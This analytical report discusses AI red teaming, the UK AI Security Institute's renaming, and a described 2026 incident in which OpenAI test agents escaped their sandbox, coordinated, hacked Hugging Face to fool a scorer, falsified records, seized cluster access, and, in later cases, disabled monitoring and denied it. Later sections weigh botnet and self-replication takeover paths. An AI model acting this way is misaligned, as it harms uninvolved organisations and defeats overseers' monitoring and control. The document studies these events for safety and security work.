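Feffer and colleagues found little agreement on what red teaming involved. A 2023 US executive order on AI mentioned it eight times and defined it to cover discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and misuse. The researchers examined six exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes for each task, and some kept returning to whatever harm was easiest to produce. Two developers reported testing for six or seven months before release. All six exercises found problems, but none led a developer to withhold the model. The researchers concluded that using red teaming to quiet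 every regulatory concern "verges on security theater".

Their finding about releases is weaker than it sounds, because they found the exercises through news stories and public reports, and a company that cancelled a model after testing would have had little reason to make the exercise public. They also reported that every exercise had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. That is a good reason to continue red teaming, but not to treat it as certification that a model is safe.

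*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a related complaint, that AI red teams focus too much on technical flaws in models, when red teaming was originally meant to question a whole plan. Microsoft's AI red team does look beyond the model. The company formed it out of its existing red teams in 2018, and by October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. In one operation, testers prompted a product in a less common language to discover the names of its internal functions. They then used planted text to get a script that ran those functions, and executed it to extract users' private data.

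The same team also simulates users who mean no harm. Its testers have posed as a chatbot user who had lost a loved one. They also asked an image generator 50 times for a scene with a secretary and a boss, without specifying gender, to see which gender it gave each. A conventional red team would have no reason to run either test. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the harms such tests look for are harder to judge than ordinary vulnerabilities, which testers can usually reproduce, explain and rate.

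This partly answers the complaint about narrowness, but not Khlaaf's complaint. Microsoft's testers look for risks and product teams fix them, which is different from testing whether the company's defenders would notice an attack. Microsoft also wrote the account itself and chose its five case studies.

Bullwinkel and colleagues end by arguing that it is unrealistic to expect technical advances alone to "solve" AI safety, a point many alignment researchers would dispute. In their view, defenders can only raise the cost of an attack, ideally well above what the attacker would gain, by repeatedly finding and fixing flaws. They expect developers to largely contain prompt injection, as they have the buffer overflow, a memory flaw of the early 2000s. An alignment researcher could agree about prompt injection and still object that this method depends on being able to make the next fix, which people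 by definition can't do after a loss of control.

### Three meanings of "AI security"

Even within the security field, "AI security" can refer to three kinds of work, according to one practitioner who came to the subject from national security and has worked on it since 2020. The first is securing AI systems against outsiders who manipulate them, for example with planted text or poisoned training data. The second is using AI for attack or defence, as when Claude Mythos Preview finds flaws in a browser. The third is protecting AI companies from theft, especially theft of a model by a foreign state.

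The practitioner worries that interest in model theft is crowding out work on the security of deployed systems. A company could protect its model perfectly from theft and still sell an assistant that any stranger can hijack by email. Treating AI as a national asset could also lead to secrecy and demands for government access. In the 1990s, governments similarly wanted a way into encrypted messages, which criminals could also have exploited. The practitioner recalls that people in AI safety had long considered work on deployed systems too short-term, and became interested in security mainly when it meant keeping models away from China.

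This is one person's impression, and the steady research on prompt injection since 2022 suggests that work on the systems has continued. But the term "AI security" is ambiguous. A government that promised more money for it could spend the money on safer email assistants, bug-finding tools or guards for a data centre, and people who had asked for one of these might get another.

### The renaming of the UK's institute

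Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Security had been part of its remit from the start, as the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* had stated that "Both AI safety and security are in scope".

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The institute would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on "bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start.

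The Center for Data Innovation thought the new name achieved little, because the institute had always dealt mainly with extreme risks. It thought the main change was the end of a commitment to consider problems such as bias and disinformation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" about the same change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

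Security people were unenthusiastic about the rebranding. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios that it was a mistake to classify some problems as bias and others as content. He feared that people would start to see AI safety as censorship. He also doubted that the rebranding would change much, since everything done so far had been "largely ineffective anyway". Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs, noted that some safety work, such as preventing AI-generated child abuse images, seemed to be continuing.

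An alignment researcher who had worked at the institute later attributed this kind of rebranding to politics. The researcher said the Trump administration and technology companies had tied "AI safety" to arguments about "wokeness" and used the association to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction.

Khlaaf (2025), by then chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, feared in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear models for military use before they were ready. Khlaaf also wanted evaluation kept separate from industry partnerships. The government had announced an agreement with Anthropic along with the institute's new name.

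The alignment researchers' subject remained part of the institute's work after the change. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In October 2025 a minister still listed autonomous systems among the institute's concerns (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In March 2026 another minister answered a question about loss of control by pointing to the institute's research (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On its website, UK AISI describes itself as the largest government team working on "AI safety and security research".

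The institute gained no power over AI companies when it was renamed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but point out that it can't compel companies to hand over their models, so it relies on their goodwill.

By October 2026 the institute's researchers were using both vocabularies. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined what they called a "security incident", the July test in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code past real people. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advised evaluators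 to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model believes that nothing is real.

This was a safety failure by Lin and colleagues' definition, because no outsider had attacked the institute, but it was an attack from the point of view of the developer whom Mythos 5 pressed to approve its code.

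## Whether a misbehaving agent is a failed control or an adversary

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, was in much the same position as that developer. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but did not say whose agent it was. Cyber Daily quotes the company as saying the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. Five days later OpenAI said the attacker was a combination of its own models, which it had been testing.

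Security commentators mostly concluded that OpenAI had failed to contain and monitor a dangerous program. Alignment researchers were more struck that the agents had cheated and organised themselves in ways nobody had requested. Both descriptions are accurate, but the two groups disagree about which one explains the break-in, and so about which fix would prevent another.

### The break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a specified software vulnerability and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards to measure the most they could do. Each was supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

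According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first left a note for others on 12 May, during a training run, and agents first gained unintended internet access on 26 May. The agents left their notes in an internal service that supplied them with software. In early July they used the service so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes. The company restarted its tests on 7 July, and within a day agents were leaving notes again.

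Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. An agent with an impossible task posted a request for help, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the improvised message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, set up mailboxes and, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, began signing messages cryptographically.

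About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent found working login credentials on 10 July, and two days later the group controlled much of the company's infrastructure. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data. Some running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. According to Hugging Face's account, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, the agents were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days, and about 17,600 of their actions were recovered.

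Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster. Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *AI #195*, quotes OpenAI as saying that five agents changed evaluation settings that day and retrieved private grading code. A security alert the same day finally led OpenAI to investigate.

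### What the agents were looking for

Early reports, such as SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, said that the model had cheated on its test by hacking the place that held the answers. Wijk and colleagues found a different motive. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified vulnerability. They hoped to find records on Hugging Face that would show how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

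Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, which was the main motive for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or the records of other agents' attempts.

OpenAI's scorer, however, checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Their attack on another company lasted several days and did not improve their scores.

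The figures on motives are less certain than the outline of events. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them. They did not check its classification of motives in detail and could not rule out that it had misled them. They spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main research model themselves. OpenAI agreed the questions with them in advance and could redact non-public information. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

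### The evidence for a failed control

OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face breach. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using a board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) found serious gaps in both monitoring and governance.

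Other commentators focused on the test environment. Keirstead, a security specialist, asked in The Stack why it had any route to the outside, and said nobody seemed to have been monitoring it. He was largely right about the monitoring, as OpenAI later acknowledged that its programs for reading models' written reasoning had not been running on these evaluations. OpenAI also said it had tested the sandbox and that the agents had escaped through previously unknown flaws. Srinivas Mukkamala, who runs the security company Securin, told SecurityBrief New Zealand that nobody had tested the isolation against an autonomous attacker. A writer for WeLiveSecurity, ESET's blog, blamed "a human failing to control the AI agents involved" and rejected the idea that the attack had been too fast to stop.

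The best support for this view comes from OpenAI, which estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had already improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight. The monitoring also depends on agents writing down their plans. The July agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but apparently did not try to disguise their reasoning. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, models trained against a monitor of this kind learned to hide their intent, so the monitor's usefulness depends partly on how the developer trains the model.

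Some commentators went further and argued that the agents had only done what people told them to. Cools, an expert quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), said the system had "followed specific instructions based on the prompt". Cools said this in July, before the transcripts were available. The transcripts contradict the claim, because the instructions limited each agent to the specified vulnerability. In the same article, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said the agents showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in an LLM's hacking.

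Egon Rinderer of the software company NinjaOne told Cyber Daily that good malware had done nearly all of this before. That's a fair description of the techniques, but people write malware to attack something, and nobody at OpenAI had chosen Hugging Face as a target.

### The evidence for misalignment

OpenAI says four kinds of misalignment contributed to the incident. The agents hacked their reward, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another.

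Many of the agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the 533 agents on the board at the height of the attack took part. Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it treated that post as authorisation. Across all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

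OpenAI traced some of this to training. During one of the runs that produced the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and the training reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication between agents also rose. Earlier experiments on reward hacking had shown that training could produce a tendency that spreads, but those researchers had intended to produce it and OpenAI had not.

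The evidence for scheming is much weaker. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records, all of them apparently small tests of a method for fooling the scorer. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about deceiving people, although some gave malicious changes innocent-sounding descriptions. A few agents declined to take part. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed.

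In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts considered the incident far from the worst misbehaviour that safety researchers worry about. Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence after the investigation, called it "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. These views are compatible because the agents had a narrow aim and mostly left their reasoning visible, but several hundred of them still attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task.

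### What each side would repair

An agent causes harm of this kind only if it attempts something and the attempt succeeds. Let *A* be the attempt and *S* its success. Then

*P*(harm) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*S* | *A*)

Better training reduces the first factor, and better isolation and monitoring reduce the second. If the main fault lay in the controls, closing the gaps should end the incidents, even with the same model. If it lay in the model, agents given impossible tasks should keep looking for other ways out after the gaps are closed.

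OpenAI's repair in early July accidentally tested this. The security team closed a known route and erased the board, and new agents built another within a day. That supports the alignment researchers' view, because the repair removed one opportunity to misbehave but not the tendency. A security engineer could reply that the repair was poor, since every agent could still reach the shared service and no one was reading the agents' reasoning.

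OpenAI also measured how often the model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. Ordinary controls seem to have helped here, though a prompt only influences what a model attempts and doesn't limit what it can reach. The reduction might also be too small when thousands of agents are running. Suppose one agent in 100 would attempt an attack, and the usual set-up cuts this to one in 10,000. Among 20,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one still tries is about 86%. Even one agent can matter, since the July message board started with a single agent's request.

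The Cloud Security Alliance argued that controls based on predicting a model's behaviour were "the wrong approach entirely", because no one can list everything a model might try. It recommended enforcing a boundary from outside the model. That is sensible advice about particular techniques, but the circumstances of the incident were more predictable. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI could have removed them or limited how long agents spent on them, which would have taken much less work than rebuilding a network.

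Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois suggests an approach between the two. In Ramesh (2026), *When the sandbox won't hold*, he criticises OpenAI for assessing the model's intent only at the start of the test. He would reassess an agent each time it gains a new capability, and reconsider whether its task should continue.

OpenAI is changing both its controls and its training. It is isolating its sandboxes more strictly and now requires reasoning to be monitored whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. New training rewards agents for recognising a broken task and stopping, and teaches them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them. In August the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.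 *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Matt Hartman, a former US cybersecurity official, who called such losses of capability and speed a familiar trade-off in security.

### Whether motive matters to a defender

Hugging Face's staff could revoke credentials and shut the intruder out without knowing the reason for the attack. *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* quotes their account of using AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days to "match the adversary's speed". They used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after the safeguards on commercial models had hindered their work.

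The SANS article, by contrast, stated that there was "no external adversary". It described the incident from OpenAI's side, where the agents resembled insiders. For Hugging Face, they were outsiders with an objective and considerable capabilities, which is all Rescorla's description of an attacker requires. Willison called the incident an accidental attack. That describes OpenAI's part well, but the agents planned their steps and assigned one another jobs.

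Considering motive helps a victim work out what an intruder wanted and whether it will come back. A criminal might sell stolen records or demand a ransom. OpenAI's agents had no use for customers' data, but this is only partly reassuring because they also put private material in a public dataset.

These agents also fit poorly with Ptacek's economic argument that attackers look for a way in only when it is likely to pay. They weren't spending their own money or risking arrest. A small organisation that no criminal would bother with could become a target because it stores something an agent identifies as possibly useful for a test. Companies deciding how much protection they need therefore have a good reason to consider motive before an attack as well.

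### The Medicare portal and the weakened monitors

OpenAI kept finding other cases and had published 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Most of the cases preceded the repairs, which suggests that weak controls mattered. But OpenAI may also have searched those months more thoroughly, and its research models were changing over the same period.

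One case involved an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that an OpenAI agent breached the portal in June but the government wasn't told until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

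The breach is consistent with either explanation. An agent determined to finish a task could have entered the portal, and so could one that had wandered onto a badly protected site. To tell them apart, investigators would need the agent's instructions and reasoning, and would have to check whether it recognised that it had no permission. Responsibility for the delay is easier to assign. Whatever the agent was doing, the people responsible for the portal needed to know about the breach to check what it had exposed, and people at OpenAI should have told them.

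The disclosures about monitoring are harder to explain as a failure of controls alone. In ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), OpenAI described two recent cases where agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI was using such agents internally. SANS had found some comfort in OpenAI's deliberate decision to switch off safeguards for the July test, but the agents described in October interfered with a safeguard that was switched on.

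A security engineer would still ask why an agent could change the system that was monitoring it. Under least privilege, the agent would have no such access, and how it understood its instructions wouldn't matter much. This is a strong objection, and the problem has a fairly obvious fix, but the objection doesn't explain the denial.

OpenAI said that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Over-persistence could lead an agent to remove a monitor that was slowing it down. It is less clear why the agent would then deny doing so, unless it had lost track of its own actions, as LLMs sometimes do. Researchers could test whether the false statements were mistakes by repeating the situation many times. If they were, agents should sometimes confess to changes they hadn't made. If nearly all the false statements hid a violation, and they became more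 common when an honest answer would lead to retraining, concealment would be a much better explanation.

Boone also mentions a later OpenAI report that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If that continues, a monitor that would have caught the July agents may miss later ones.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance, and wants a court order, repayment of people's losses and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

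California Attorney General Bonta dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that Bonta held OpenAI responsible at a press conference and refused to "pass off the blame to machines".

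Bonta's case sounds like the security commentators' view, but it also depends on the alignment researchers' evidence. He argues that OpenAI should have expected harm because it knew its models could take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions". The attack would have been harder to foresee if the models had no such tendency, so the tendency adds to OpenAI's responsibility instead of excusing it.

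An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit singled out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a weak answer on foreseeability, since a problem known to the whole industry is easier to foresee. Pusateri also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

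No court has ruled on the allegations, and some of the facts are in dispute. Bonta says that, by its own account, OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But in its August report, OpenAI wrote that its own alert led it to the connection and that it then notified Hugging Face. Bonta also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and he accuses the company of refusing to give details of every case. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, though the two figures may count different things.

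### Evidence that could settle the question

After the break-in, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR's questions include whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned repairs would address the cause. OpenAI has published its own findings on the first question, but an outside team would need access to the training data and the model to check them.

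A more direct test would try the two repairs separately and together. Researchers could give impossible tasks to agents with the old training and agents with the new training, and run each group under both the old and new controls, on a copy of the network with a decoy in place of Hugging Face. If the retrained agents stopped and reported the problem even under the old controls, the training would have worked. If the old agents made as many attempts under the new controls as under the old ones but failed, the controls would be preventing harm without changing what the agents tried to do. If those agents began to attack the monitors, a security team would have good reason to plan for them as it would for any other adversary.

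The result would be hard to trust if agents could recognise the test, so the researchers would have to vary the clues. They would also need to count both blocked attempts and successful break-ins, because a fall in break-ins alone wouldn't show whether the agents had stopped trying. OpenAI could start counting both with the agents it already uses.

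## Whether known defences would stop a rogue AI

OpenAI's agents ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so the company could shut them down once it noticed the attack on Hugging Face. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of agents that would be much harder to stop because they would have a botnet, a network of hijacked machines that take orders over the internet.

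Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei thought a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that in as little as 6 to 12 months, such agents might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

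Amodei described what a swarm might be able to do, without predicting that one would do it. But Sabin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Amodei gave few specifics, and security experts objected within days.

### The critics' reasons

Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's NCSC, said this was "not a credible warning". Johnson reports Martin's complaint that Amodei hadn't explained how the swarm would exploit its targets, how the botnet would last or how it would escape the police. In *AI Security Risks*, Brenner (2026) reports Martin's argument that the scenario would work only if three decades of defences were missing or failed. Companies divide their networks so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest, and they watch for unusual activity. Other defences absorb floods of malicious traffic, and there are organised efforts to break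 up botnets. Martin called the claim "a thought experiment masquerading as an evidence-based warning".

Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who runs threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, took the summer's incidents seriously but objected to the conclusions people drew from them. He described "magical thinking" in which AI can hack everything, can therefore control everything, and will therefore kill everyone. He blamed OpenAI even though he sits on its Frontier Risk Council. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he considered the Hugging Face attack an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. If he is right, the attack is weak evidence of what agents could do to a well-defended target.

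Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, told CBS News that people couldn't unplug a frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, a former information security specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, saw "zero chance" of Anthropic's most capable models doing this, because they need what are in effect supercomputers, which exist almost entirely in data centres.

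Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, made an economic version of this argument. An ordinary botnet costs very little to run. In 2016 one called Mirai, built from hijacked cameras and video recorders, attacked a company that helps browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Reddit and Netflix unreachable for most of a day. Lee (2026) wrote in *Secure What Is Already Here* that an AI botnet "has to think, and thinking is not free". If it uses a commercial model, the provider keeps a log and can close the account, and if it uses an open one, somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity. Lee told Sabin that this was a clear means of control that defenders had never had over a botnet.

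Greg Notch, the chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called a malicious swarm "far-fetched". He said that anyone can invent science-fiction plots if they don't have to show how the concept would become reality. He was criticising the argument more than giving a reason to think the attack impossible, and Amodei could answer him by explaining how such an attack would happen.

To take over the internet, a swarm would have to get into very different systems, keep its access, find computing power and survive an organised attempt to remove it. If *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>4</sub> are the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones, then

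*P*(takeover) = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × *p*<sub>3</sub> × *p*<sub>4</sub>

If a plan has four stages and a 30% chance of success at each, it has about a 0.8% chance of succeeding overall. This favours the critics, because a story with many steps tends to sound more likely than it is. But a better model would probably do better at every stage, and if the chance at each stage doubled to 60%, the overall chance would rise to about 13%. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone could be right to dismiss the scenario for one model and wrong to dismiss it for the next.

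### Getting into very different systems

Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible, because it runs across different networks and technologies. An exploit for one company's router usually doesn't work on another's. Agents can find new flaws much faster than people can, and the AI Security Institute's tests show that the best models can break into a hardened network. But each new kind of system still takes work to break into, and there are an enormous number of kinds.

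Dhamani also asked what "take over" means in practice. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, was thinking of damage, and said persistent swarms could already cause billions of dollars' worth. They would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Customers routinely install a provider's updates, so an attacker who controls the updates doesn't need a separate way into each customer's network.

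Ortutay recalls the 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices in many countries. The outage is strong evidence that a failure at one supplier can cause havoc worldwide, but weaker evidence that an attacker could maintain a botnet this way. The update crashed computers, which made the failure obvious, but an attacker who wants to keep using the machines has to leave them running.

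Madduluri therefore answers the objection that a swarm would have to hack everything, but not Martin's question about how it would stay in the systems it hacked. The suppliers worth attacking also tend to have better defences than their customers. A company like Google can strengthen its systems fairly quickly, while Ortutay notes that schools, hospitals and water treatment plants can take years to patch theirs.

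### Keeping access

Lee expects most AI-assisted attacks to be easy to detect. He thinks spies who need to stay hidden in a network for years won't delegate that work to an AI agent. A swarm of agents big enough to threaten the internet would be even easier to detect, and Hugging Face took only days to find and remove its intruders.

But Lee also gives a reason to worry about persistence. Once defenders publish a way of detecting an attack, someone can use a model to develop a countermeasure overnight. Defenders usually benefit from sharing what they know, and this would make sharing riskier.

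Nobody monitors large parts of the internet. 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese explainer on Amodei's claim, describes four botnets that American, German and Canadian authorities acted against in March 2026, which had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. An infected camera can keep filming the front door while it attacks a website, so its owner has no reason to look for a problem.

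The defences Martin lists are those of an organisation with security staff, which few homes have. A swarm could probably keep control of neglected devices for a long time. It would have far more trouble with the banks, power companies and cloud providers it would need for anything close to control of the internet.

### Finding computing power

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the fear would feel more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. He called the idea "completely unrealistic" because the smartest models need massive data centres.

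Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, suggested that a model could run in somebody else's data centre, either by paying a cloud provider or by using an account without its owner's knowledge. Its developer could then no longer switch it off. July's agents had already gained administrator access to a cluster at OpenAI, so a model can be out of its owner's control even if it is confined to data centres. But few companies own data centres that large, and they can cut off a customer. Lee would also expect the intruder to show up on a bill.

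On 12 October Anthropic published its own answer to the hardware objection, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), which examined small models with 30 billion parameters or fewer. Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and a model with fewer of them needs less memory. To spread, a model has to find a machine, get permission to run programs on it, set up the software it needs, and repeat the process from there. Earlier research had shown agents copying a model across a cluster of powerful chips. Spreading across household devices is harder because they vary so much, and ordinary malware can't adapt to a device its author never considered.

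In the experiments, a 9-billion-parameter model got another model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study, describes a fuller test in which GLM-5.2, a larger open model, tried to spread an 8-billion-parameter model across an isolated network of eight machines. It reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other. Passing debugging notes from one generation to the next raised the success rate for setting up a model from 45% to as much as 84%.

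These runs were easier than a real attack because the researchers had removed some security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). GLM-5.2 was also spreading a model smaller than itself. In a true replicator, each copy must be able to make the next one, but models that fit on cheap devices still made mistakes when they had to do every step in order. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

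To test whether cheap devices could run a useful model, the researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model between them by hand. The model produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token page would take about 43 minutes. A botnet called Kimwolf once controlled more than 2 million devices, many of them boxes like these. Two million such boxes, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the model, with the combined computing power of roughly 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips.

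The estimate supports both sides. The limit Lee describes doesn't apply here, because the owners of the TV boxes would pay for the electricity. But 40 chips is very little for an attack on the entire internet. Lee cites OpenAI's figure of three million GPU-hours (hours of work by one such chip) for cleaning up after the July attack. Forty comparable chips would need more than eight years to do that work. Nobody has published how much computing the attack itself used.

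Agents could hijack machines without running a model on most of them. The worms that Hutchins described spread across the world in minutes or days without any AI, and agents would only have to write such a program once. Sabin mentions researchers at the company Calif who used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking on anything. People directed that project, but it suggests that Lee overestimated how much AI a botnet needs. A fixed program can't adapt when defenders respond, so the swarm would still need a model running somewhere, though perhaps on far fewer machines.

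### Surviving a takedown

Police often break up a botnet by seizing the servers that send it orders, but Zhou and Freeman warn that their replicator would have no central point to shut off. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by the idea of a worm that could improvise ways to hijack devices, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

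Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat "less novel than it seems" in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, and the lack of a central server is not new. Long before LLMs, criminals built botnets whose machines passed orders to one another, and the authorities disrupted some of them, including GameOver Zeus in 2014.

The replicator would also be slow. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over a period of days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become 2 million in about two months, while Mirai infected more than 65,000 on its first day. Suppose that the number doubles every *d* days and that defenders clean or disconnect a fraction *f* of the infected devices each day. The botnet shrinks if

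2<sup>1/*d*</sup> × (1 − *f*) < 1

With *d* = 3, defenders have to remove a little over a fifth of the infected devices every day. A company could do that on its own network, but doing it to millions of TV boxes in private homes would need help from internet providers in many countries. If that help took two months to organise, the botnet would already be as big as Kimwolf. A swarm could also keep some copies inactive until the takedown was over. The critics are right that coordinated takedowns work, but past ones targeted operators who did not have an agent on each device trying to regain access.

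### How much a warning has to show

Brenner says security people want anyone who warns of a catastrophe to provide evidence, "plausible attack paths" and realistic estimates of what defences can do. An attack path is the series of steps from an attacker's starting point to the goal. Defenders ask for one so they can check each step and block whichever is easiest to stop. Without one, they can't tell whether to buy new equipment, change a password policy or do nothing.

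Brenner thinks Amodei's exaggeration gave opponents an easy reason to dismiss the larger warning, but he didn't want doubts about a takeover to become an excuse for ignoring demonstrated risks. The reactions he recommended included an article by the security writer Daniel Miessler on a "slow path to AI takeover" and a LinkedIn post by Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, about her "beloved cybersnarkosphere".

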